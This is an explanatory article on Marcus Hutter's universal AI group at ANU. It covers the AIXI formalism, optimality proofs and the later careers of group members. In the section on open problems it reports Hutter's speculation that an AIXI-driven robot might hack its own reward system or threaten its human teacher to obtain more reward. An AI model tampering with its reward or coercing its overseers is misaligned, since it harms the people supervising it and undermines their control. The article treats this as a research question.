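# Marcus Hutter's universal AI group at the Australian National University and where its members went

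## The theory the group worked on

Universal artificial intelligence, or Universal AI, is a mathematical theory of agents that learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. Its central agent, AIXI, is an ideal that no real computer can run. The German computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, and from 2006 he led a small group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra that studied it and tried to build weaker versions. Many of the group's students and collaborators later joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, including several who joined its safety team, and some moved on to OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. They had this theory in common, and *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) sets it out in 500 pages.

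The core of the theory is older than the Canberra group. Hutter came to the subject after a doctorate in theoretical physics in Munich and several years of writing medical software. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Marcus Hutter*, he joined IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, in 2000. He left in 2006 to become an associate professor at ANU and a senior researcher at NICTA, a national research centre for information technology, and became a full professor in 2011. According to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he moved to DeepMind in 2019 and is still an honorary professor at ANU. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) already contained AIXI, and his doctoral student Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, did almost all the research for his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), at IDSIA. Hutter and Legg also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, by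 Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind report that uses AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence.

### Actions, observations and rewards

The theory is set in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from reward. In each cycle $k$, the agent sends an action $a_k$ to the environment, which then returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

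*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game of two coins. In each cycle the agent guesses whether the toss will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. It then observes the coins and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. If the coins are fair, a guess of 1 is right half the time, and guesses of 0 and 2 are each right a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. That policy can be bad with heavily biased coins, and the agent can learn this only by keeping track of the results.

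The history is the full record of the exchange, $a_1 o_1 r_1 a_2 o_2 r_2 \ldots$. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that turns any history into the next action. An environment, written $\mu$ or $\nu$, is a rule that turns any history and action into probabilities for the next observation and reward. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the next observation depends only on the present state and action (the Markov assumption). Universal AI drops this assumption and lets the next observation depend on the whole history, which is why the term "history-based reinforcement learning" often appears in the group's papers. Even very simple environments can require some memory. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, and an agent that looks only at its latest observation never discovers the pattern.

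The drawback of this generality is that a history grows with every cycle and so never repeats. The agent therefore cannot look up how the same situation turned out last time, and has to reason from hypotheses about how the environment works.

### Mixtures and the universal prior

AIXI handles those hypotheses in the Bayesian way. It starts with a class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible environments and gives each one a weight $w_\nu$, its degree of belief that $\nu$ is the true environment. The weighted average of their predictions is the mixture environment $\xi$:

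$$\xi(o_1r_1\ldots o_tr_t \mid a_1\ldots a_t) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu(o_1r_1\ldots o_tr_t \mid a_1\ldots a_t)$$

After each cycle, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of what happened under that environment, then rescales the weights so that they again sum to 1. If that probability is zero, the environment's weight becomes zero and stays there.

Legg gives the example of a coin that is either two-headed, two-tailed or fair, with each possibility starting at a weight of one third. Four heads in a row rule out the two-tailed coin and leave the fair coin with a weight of 1/17 and the two-headed coin with 16/17. The mixture then gives a fifth head a probability of 33/34, which is short of certainty because a fair coin could also have produced the first four heads.

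Hutter drew on Ray Solomonoff's work on sequence prediction in the 1960s to choose the class of environments and their starting weights. The class contains every computable environment. The weight of each is about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every additional bit halves the weight. These weights are called the universal prior. They are a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely, but every hypothesis keeps some weight until the evidence contradicts it. Legg gives the example of a program in the language C that prints an endless row of 1s. It fits on one short line, whereas a program for the digits of $\pi$ would be at least ten times as long, so the row of 1s starts out far more probable.

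The universal prior works very well for pure prediction. Solomonoff proved that if a computable process $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits, the universal predictor's expected squared errors, measured against a predictor that knows $\mu$ and summed over the whole infinite sequence, total at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}K(\mu)$. For a process with a 100-bit description, the total is at most about 35. Because the total is finite, the errors must approach zero. Much of the research on AIXI is about how much of this guarantee still holds when the predictor also acts and its actions change what it sees next.

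The prior is partly arbitrary because program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine alters each $K$ by no more than a fixed number of bits. This difference matters little in the long run, but a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, and early in an agent's life that may determine everything it does.

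### The AIXI formula

AIXI is the agent that plans as well as possible in the mixture environment built from the universal prior. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in cycle $k$ in one line, for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\ldots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

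The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal Turing machine and $q$ is a program for it, a candidate environment that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The last sum runs over all programs that reproduce the history so far and then continue with one particular future. Each program adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to the weight of that future, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. All of AIXI's learning happens in this sum, which excludes programs once they contradict the history. The programs are deterministic, but they also cover noisy environments, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

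The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over the environment's possible responses, and each maximum picks the best action given the responses so far. Chess programs search in a similar way, except that they use the opponent's strongest reply where AIXI uses an average. Looking ahead matters even in simple cases. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. An agent that maximises only its next reward will always rest. The $\arg\max$ selects the action with the highest value, and AIXI takes it.

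Many papers replace the fixed lifetime $m$ with discounting, under which a reward counts for less the later it comes. With a discount factor of 0.95 per cycle, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away is worth about 0.42 now.

Suppose there are only two possible environments, the first with a program of 3 bits and the second with a program of 5 bits. Their raw weights are $2^{-3}=1/8$ and $2^{-5}=1/32$, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. The agent chooses once between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and action B does the reverse. The expected reward is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the agent picks A.

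Now suppose that before it chooses, the agent sees a signal that has probability 0.1 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. Bayes' rule gives

$$0.8\times 0.1 = 0.08, \qquad 0.2\times 0.9 = 0.18,$$

and after division by their sum, 0.26, the weights are about 0.31 and 0.69. The agent now picks B. The more complex hypothesis started at a disadvantage of four to one, and a single observation was enough to overturn it.

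The same example shows why AIXI explores without being instructed to. If the agent looks for the signal before choosing, there is a 0.74 probability that the signal is absent and it picks A, and a 0.26 probability that the signal is present and it picks B. Its expected reward is $0.72+0.18=0.90$, compared with 0.80 if it chooses without looking, so it would give up any reward smaller than 0.1 for the chance to look. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores only where it expects the information to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough about the environment.

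### Legg-Hutter intelligence

The same ingredients yield a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of the agent $\pi$ in the environment $\mu$, and $E$ is the class of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. That cap keeps the sum finite and makes discounting unnecessary. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ again expresses the preference for simplicity, so success in simple environments counts most.

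The measure favors agents that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, since it gains at least a little in almost every environment. AIXI has the highest score of all, but this is weaker evidence for AIXI than it may seem, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. Someone who doubts that AIXI is the right ideal has the same reason to doubt the measure. Legg and Hutter also concede that changing the Turing machine can change which of two agents scores higher, although they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple. Genewein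 and colleagues mention the further criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems that have to be useful in this one.

### What the theory left open

When Hutter arrived in Canberra the definitions were in place, but three gaps remained, and they shaped much of the group's research.

AIXI cannot be computed. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, so nobody can run all the candidate environments and discard the ones that fail. Even if the weights were known, the search through every possible future would be too large to carry out. Hutter's book contains a computable relative, AIXI*tl*, which outperforms any other agent with a time limit $t$ and a space limit $l$, but its running time includes a factor of $2^l$, which exceeds $10^{30}$ at $l=100$. This left the practical problem of approximating AIXI and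 the theoretical problem of determining exactly how uncomputable it is.

It was also unclear in what sense AIXI is optimal. By construction, it earns the highest expected reward on average over the universal prior. That does not make it the best agent in each environment, and no agent that has to learn could be. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty banknotes and offers them one at a time. A sensible person soon learns to answer "yes" every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round, so a fool might survive when a sensible person would not. The early proofs showed that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some, but Legg observed that this could be true even if every general agent, including AIXI, did badly most of the time. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter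 still wrote only that AIXI would be an optimal agent for any computable environment *if* the optimality theorems for prediction and decision-making carried over to it. On the web page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he offers 100 to 500 euros for progress on bounds for AIXI's performance in finite time. Some later results were unfavorable to AIXI, including a proof by Hutter and his student Jan Leike that relies on badly chosen universal priors.

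The remaining gap is that the formula does not distinguish a reward for doing the task from one the agent obtained by interfering with the source of the reward, because $r_k$ is just a number supplied from outside. Hutter raised the issue in 2012 by imagining a robot with AIXI for a brain and a human teacher who hands out part of its reward. He asked whether the robot would hack its own reward system, as a person takes drugs, and answered "likely no", because dying early would deprive it of too much later reward. But he also listed a form of manipulation in which it might threaten the teacher to get more. He offered these as guesses and described many of the questions about such a robot as essentially unexplored. The formula also places the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by actions and percepts, and so has no direct way to represent the agent's hardware as something that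 the world or the agent could alter.

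## Who belonged to the group and where they went

Some of the people who worked on these gaps were Hutter's doctoral students at ANU. One had been his student in Switzerland, and others studied or worked elsewhere and wrote papers with him. Here, "former member" means anyone who studied, worked or regularly published with the Canberra group, with or without an ANU degree.

Databases are a poor guide to who belonged to the group. Hutter's entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online register of doctorates and their supervisors, lists only one student, Joel Veness, who received his doctorate from the University of New South Wales in 2011. The entry includes no doctorates from ANU, although Jan Leike and Elliot Catt both name Hutter as a supervisor in their theses there. It also omits Shane Legg.

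Theses are better evidence of who belonged to the group than co-authored papers, since they usually give a date, a university and the supervisors' names. Co-authored papers show that people collaborated, but a list of authors alone doesn't show who employed them or whether any of them was a student at the time.

### Students, supervisors and outside collaborators

Legg, the best-known person connected with the group, was never an ANU student. He received his doctorate under Hutter from the University of Lugano, two years after Hutter left for Canberra.

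Veness came from another Australian university and later became a supervisor. The title page of *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) lists Hutter and Veness as supervisors, and Catt thanks Veness for supervision that often ran past working hours. Catt also credits guidance from Laurent Orseau, an outside collaborator who co-wrote papers with the group over many years, including a 2017 paper on exploration with Leike, Hutter and Tor Lattimore.

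Lattimore studied at ANU. The university's record of his thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, gives no date, but he was publishing with Hutter by 2012. He asked how fast an agent can learn and how large a class of environments it can learn in.

Hutter also employed postdoctoral researchers, who are harder to trace because they wrote no thesis there. *Complete SiteMap of Marcus Hutter' HomePage* marks postdoc positions from 2007 and 2009 as filled but names no one. Peter Sunehag may have been a postdoc in the group. He proofread parts of Leike's thesis, and Leike thanks him separately from the students. This places him near the group in 2016 but doesn't establish what post he held.

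### The students around Leike in 2016

The acknowledgements of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) give the fullest list of the student circle, naming eleven "fellow students": John Aslanides, Emily Cutts Worthington, Mayank Daswani, Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Sultan Javed, Tian Kruger, Jarryd Martin, Alexander Mascolo, Roshan Shariff and Buck Shlegeris. Javed is almost certainly the Sultan Javed Majeed who published with Hutter in 2018.

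Leike gives no degree or university for any of the eleven. Some may have been undergraduates or master's students, and some may not have studied in Canberra, since Leike also spent three months at the University of Alberta and was a guest at the University of Freiburg while travelling in Europe.

Other documents link several of them to Hutter's research. ML Anthology's *Hutter, Marcus*, a list of his conference papers, includes a 2017 paper on exploration by Martin, Suraj Narayanan Sasikumar, Everitt and Hutter, a 2018 review of the literature on the safety of general AI by Everitt, Gary Lea and Hutter, and papers by Majeed and Hutter from 2018 and 2019. Hutter credits Aslanides and others with a web demonstration of AIXI in 2017. Leike's list of eleven is broad but incomplete, since it omits Sasikumar, who wrote the 2017 exploration paper with Hutter and two people on the list.

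The same acknowledgements show an early link to organisations concerned with AI risk. Leike thanks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, "for enabling me to run MIRIx research workshops". MIRIx was MIRI's name for workshops that people outside its staff organised locally. MIRI is usually described as having funded them, which fits Leike's wording, but he doesn't mention money for the workshops or give their dates or attendance.

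The sponsors he lists for travel support include MIRI, Google DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. Oxford and DeepMind were his next two employers, so he had ties to both before he finished his doctorate. He also thanks Filan, Cutts Worthington, Daswani and Shlegeris for encouraging him to read more of Less Wrong and Slate Star Codex, two blogs whose writers often discussed AI risk.

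### Hutter's move and the last Canberra students

Catt belongs to a later cohort. He dates his doctoral research from July 2018 to April 2022 and thanks most of his colleagues by first name only. "David", who helped to write the book, must be David Quarel, a co-author of the 2024 textbook. "Michael C", who helped him "in Macao", is very probably Michael Cohen, because Cohen, Catt and Hutter had a joint paper at an AI conference there in 2019. Two chapters of Catt's thesis come from papers with Cohen. "Sultan" is rare enough to suggest Majeed. "Matthew" and "Tom" would fit Matthew Aitchison and Everitt, but those names are too common to identify them with confidence.

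By then the group had nearly stopped recruiting. Hutter announced in 2018 that he was postponing a postdoc position and a round of doctoral scholarships, and he moved to DeepMind in London the following year. He explains in *Available Jobs and Student Projects* that he can no longer hire at ANU and can supervise new doctoral students only jointly and in exceptional circumstances. The page still carries the old invitation to apply, with scholarships of about $30,000 a year, so a visitor could think the group is recruiting as before.

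Catt was therefore at most a year and a half into his doctorate when Hutter left for London, and Hutter supervised him for more than two years after the move. The work continued with support from an Australian Research Council grant, DP150104590, which funded Catt's thesis. Hutter credits the same grant in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* for a 2023 paper by Catt, Veness, Aitchison, himself and others, and for the 2024 textbook.

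The group has no obvious end date. Its main period of admitting and graduating students ended when Hutter left in 2019, but its members continued to publish papers. Kee Siong Ng, for example, published work on AIXI agents with Samuel Yang-Zhao and Hutter in 2024. Yang-Zhao had written an earlier paper with Hutter and Majeed in 2019.

### The people and their posts

The years in the table are the dates of documents that connect each person with Hutter's work or circle, so they don't mark the start and end of a period of study or employment. "Not checked" means that the person's career was not researched. The person may still work in AI, and records of their career may exist.

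| Person | Role | Years documented | Thesis or main topic | First later post documented | Post in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Hutter | Leader of the group | From 2006 | Universal AI | DeepMind, 2019 | Senior Researcher at DeepMind and honorary professor at ANU, as of April 2026 |
| Shane Legg | Hutter's doctoral student at Lugano | 2007–2008 | *Machine Super Intelligence* | Co-founder of DeepMind | Chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind; Managing Editor of the DeepMind Institute |
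| Joel Veness | Doctoral student at New South Wales; later Catt's co-supervisor | 2011–2024 | Compression and prediction | Not checked | Not checked |
| Laurent Orseau | Outside collaborator | 2016–2024 | Exploration and search | Not checked | Not checked |
| Peter Sunehag | Proofread Leike's thesis; post not checked | 2016 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Kee Siong Ng | Co-author | 2024 | Adding knowledge to AIXI agents | Not checked | Not checked |
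| Tor Lattimore | Doctoral student at ANU | 2012–2017 | *Theory of general reinforcement learning* | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mayank Daswani | Fellow student of Leike | 2016 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Jan Leike | Doctoral student at ANU | 2016–2017 | *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Not confirmed for 2026; Anthropic in December 2025 |
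| Tom Everitt | Fellow student of Leike | 2016–2018 | Safety of general AI | Not checked | Not checked |
| Sultan Majeed | Fellow student of Leike | 2016–2019 | Learning without the Markov assumption | Not checked | Not checked |
| Elliot Catt | Doctoral student at ANU | 2018–2024 | *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* | Not checked | Not checked |
| David Quarel | Co-author of the textbook | 2022–2024 | Universal AI | Not checked | Not checked |
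| Matthew Aitchison | Co-author | 2023–2024 | Reinforcement learning on Atari games | Not checked | Not checked |
| John Aslanides | Fellow student of Leike | 2016–2017 | Web demonstration of AIXI | Not checked | Not checked |
| Jarryd Martin | Fellow student of Leike | 2016–2017 | Exploration | Not checked | Not checked |
| Michael Cohen | Co-author | 2019–2025 | Exploration and safe imitation | Not checked | Not checked |
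| Daniel Filan | Fellow student of Leike; proofread his thesis | 2016 | Not checked | Podcast host by July 2023 | Not checked |

### Legg at DeepMind

Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and he is still there. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on August 5, 2026, to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of the Gemini models. He reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive.

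Six weeks later, on September 16, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays and debate on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) will affect society. DeepMind uses the term AGI for a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reports that Legg is Managing Editor and leads the institute with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. In their introductory essay, the three warn that researchers inside and outside Google "will not always agree" and will probably change their minds as evidence comes in.

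The DeepMind Institute's first essays covered economic policy, what a good future with AGI might look like, and keeping the written reasoning of AI models open to inspection, which are subjects far from the mathematics of AIXI. DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote the essay on inspecting reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, they criticised OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning.

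In the same report, Legg, described as DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, warned that AI capabilities must not advance faster than safety measures. He rejected claims by the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia that AGI had already arrived, and kept to his earlier forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. His position gives him a public platform on AI safety but doesn't make him a member of DeepMind's safety team. Kavukcuoglu has been responsible for the work on Gemini since August.

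### Leike's route through four organisations

Of all the students, Leike has the best-documented career. He signed his thesis on November 29, 2016. According to Wikipedia's article *Jan Leike*, he spent six months as a postdoctoral fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind to do empirical research on AI safety. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he spent four years at DeepMind and moved to OpenAI in early 2021.

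These dates fit together only approximately. If the Oxford fellowship began after he signed the thesis, he reached DeepMind around the middle of 2017 and stayed a little under four years. If it began while he was still finishing the thesis, he could have been at DeepMind in London by early 2017. Either way, he joined before Hutter did, so he didn't follow his supervisor there.

At DeepMind, Leike moved from the proofs of his thesis to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a system's behaviour supply the reward. At OpenAI, he and Ilya Sutskever became co-leaders in 2023 of the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. He joined Anthropic in May 2024. *Jan Leike*, a profile from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, listed him as a co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team in December 2025.

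Filan was one of the eleven students named in the thesis and had proofread parts of it. In July 2023, seven years after he and Leike had been students together, he interviewed Leike on his podcast about AI safety and the team Leike headed at OpenAI.

### What joint papers can establish

For most of the others, the available clues to a later employer are joint papers, and some of these clues are fairly strong. Catt, Aitchison, Orseau, Veness and Hutter all co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression* and *Learning Universal Predictors*, both from 2024 and on Hutter's publication list. So did Tim Genewein, who is first author on the 2026 Google DeepMind report on machine intelligence. The same few names recur in other papers from 2023 and 2024, as one would expect of people who share a workplace.

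ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane* lists similar collaborations. Legg co-wrote a 2023 paper on what neural networks can learn with Hutter, Veness and Catt, and the four between them had links to Lugano, New South Wales and ANU. Legg also published with Everitt in 2021, and with Orseau and Victoria Krakovna in 2020.

These papers make it likely that several people in the table spent time at DeepMind. They do not show when anyone arrived, because a paper may be published a year or more after the work was done. They also do not distinguish employees from interns or outside co-authors. Hutter and Catt were writing together before either had any documented connection with DeepMind. Author lists are even weaker evidence of where people worked in late 2026. Nolan reports that Google had by then lost the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, so people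 in the table may well have changed jobs since 2024.

Cohen's papers suggest a university career. The *Marcus Hutter* page on dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning by Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio and Russell are prominent academics who have warned about AI risk. The entry does not show where Cohen worked, but it suggests that former members could keep working with Hutter without necessarily joining his employer.

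### How many joined DeepMind

Five people in the table have a doctorate on record: Legg, Veness, Lattimore, Leike and Catt. Two of the five (40%), Legg and Leike, are confirmed to have worked at DeepMind. The share is 80% if the joint papers are enough to count Veness and Catt, and 100% if Lattimore also went. Of the three people with ANU doctorates, only Leike is confirmed to have worked there. These figures exclude Hutter because he moved as a professor.

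With so few people, the fractions are weak evidence about the group as a whole. The larger problem is that people's later careers affect whether they are counted. Legg and Leike have profiles and news coverage because of what they did after their doctorates, and Legg is known largely for founding DeepMind. A student who left research, or took an ordinary programming job in Canberra, is much less likely to appear in any account of the group.

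Suppose Hutter had supervised 20 doctoral students and 8 of them, or 40%, had gone to DeepMind. If all 8 became well known but only 3 of the other 12 did, counting only the well-known students would give 8 out of 11, or 73%. These numbers are invented, but such a count overstates DeepMind's share whenever joining DeepMind makes a former student easier to find. A reliable count would require the university's complete list of Hutter's doctoral students, including those who never finished, and an equally thorough search for each one, whether or not the name was familiar.

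The share who joined DeepMind's safety team is probably much smaller. Of the five, only Leike has documented safety research there. Legg's role was company-wide, and Hutter describes himself as a senior researcher. Everitt is a strong candidate for a second member of the safety team, given his 2018 review and his 2021 paper with Legg on the incentives of AI agents. He is not counted here because Leike's acknowledgements do not show what degree Everitt was studying for.

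## Proofs about how well a universal agent can perform

Hutter's 2005 book left open in what sense AIXI is optimal, and several of his students and collaborators worked on the question. No agent that has to learn can be the best in every environment, so they looked for weaker standards that it could meet. Some of these are so weak that every agent meets them, and meeting the strictest one is dangerous.

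### Standards of optimality

Every standard uses the value of a policy, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$. This is the expected discounted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, from following the policy $\pi$ in the environment $\mu$ from cycle $t$ onwards, given the history $h_{<t}$. The optimal value, $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$, is the value of the best policy for an agent that already knows $\mu$.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also proved that it is "balanced Pareto optimal", which amounts to having the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence under its own universal prior.

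Self-optimisation is a much stronger property. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its value approaches the optimal value on every infinite history, including histories that some other policy produced. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a given class, the Bayesian agent for that class is too. But no policy is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments, so the theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI there.

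Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, relaxed the requirement by considering only the histories that the agent itself produces. They defined a strong and a weak form of asymptotic optimality, which an agent must satisfy in every environment of the class:

$$\text{strong:}\quad V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0$$

$$\text{weak:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right]\to 0$$

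An agent that makes a serious mistake in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever can be weakly optimal but not strongly optimal. It makes 11 mistakes in its first 1,024 cycles and only nine more in the next million. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a further standard, optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap to approach zero. The chance that the agent is doing badly in a given cycle then also approaches zero, though it may never stop having bad cycles. Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean.

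All three forms of asymptotic optimality compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap, where it can never recover the lost reward, therefore still counts as optimal if it does as well as it can from there. Lattimore and Hutter recognised this in 2011 and thought it was probably unavoidable.

### Why AIXI explores too little

Hutter conjectured in his book that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Orseau refuted this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key to his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over these environments. They found the result surprising because researchers usually assume that Bayesian agents strike the right balance between exploring and using what they already know.

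*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that amounts to a choice between two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B either gives 0 until some unknown cycle $i$ and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to button B giving 0 forever and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to its rewards starting at cycle $i$. The agent's discount factor is 0.9.

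In cycle 0 there is a 1/4 chance that B already works. Trying it once is worth $0.25+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875$, compared with 0.5 for always pressing A, so the agent should explore. Now suppose that it tries B in cycle 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B never pays rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx 0.46.$$

The agent presses A from then on. If B starts giving reward in cycle 200, the agent will get half the reward it could for the rest of its life, so it is not even weakly optimal. The agent correctly calculates that, with that discount factor, a search that will probably fail would lose more reward than it is expected to gain.

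### Limits on every agent

Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent could do better. They proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in deterministic computable environments under any computable discounting scheme.

Their proof starts with an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that is about to go down six times in a row has a value of at most 0.37, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making such runs for good. A second environment is identical until then, but afterwards the sixth "down" in a row and every further one gives a reward of 1. The agent never makes a run long enough to tell the two environments apart, so its value stays at or below 0.5, while a policy of going down every time has a value of $0.95^5\approx 0.77$.

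Whether an agent can be weakly optimal depends on how far ahead it looks. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent for a constant discount factor. It goes through a list of all computable environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits the history. In cycle $t$ it also starts, with probability $1/t$, a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log t$ cycles. On average it starts only about 14 bursts in its first million cycles, but it never stops exploring, and the bursts eventually become long enough to reveal any error that matters within its horizon.

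No weakly optimal agent exists for the discount function $\gamma_k=\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, under which the agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages. At cycle $t$ it gives about as much weight to the cycles up to $2t$ as to all later ones. To rule out a distant reward, it would have to keep exploring for stretches as long as its whole life so far, and it would lose too much reward by doing so, even on average.

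No computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal either. For any program that chooses actions, a computable environment can run the same program and give reward only when the agent does something else. Lattimore and Hutter did not consider this fatal, because such an environment is about as complex as the agent itself and the world is not generally adversarial in this way, although it may be if it contains other learning agents.

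### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found a more serious problem with AIXI, whose behavior can depend heavily on the choice of universal Turing machine. They proved that with an unlucky choice, AIXI can follow almost any policy, however poor, as long as that policy earns a little reward. By contrast, changing the machine behind Solomonoff's predictor changes its number of errors by no more than a constant.

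Suppose that an agent's current policy pays 0.3 per cycle. Its prior gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that any deviation from this policy leads to a reward of 0 for ever. It gives the remaining 0.1 to the truth, which is that deviating pays 1 per cycle. The expected reward per cycle from deviating is

$$0.9\times 0+0.1\times 1=0.1,$$

so the agent stays with its policy. While it stays, both hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number, and rescaling brings them back to 0.9 and 0.1. After a million cycles the agent has missed 700,000 units of reward and is as sure of its mistake as it was at the start. Odds of nine to one are not extreme, and a single informative signal could overturn them. But only the action that the agent avoids could produce that signal.

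The general construction works for any computable policy $\pi$ and any small threshold $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and define an environment $\nu$ that behaves like $\xi$ until the agent departs from $\pi$, after which it pays 0 for ever. They then combine the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture because $\xi$ gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, its belief in $\nu$ stays at $\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$, and it expects a reward of less than $\varepsilon$ from deviating. AIXI with this prior therefore keeps following $\pi$ unless it expects $\pi$ to earn $\varepsilon$ or less.

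The failure extends to very simple tasks. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly scores 1/3, while random guessing would score 1/2. In a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something on average. However, an agent that cares only about its next reward does succeed at sequence prediction, because a threat about later rewards has no effect on it.

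For agents with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles, Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference prior". They altered the Turing machine so that each program begins with a string of $m$ bits that scrambles the agent's actions. Since all strings have equal weight, what the agent does makes no difference to what it expects to see. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

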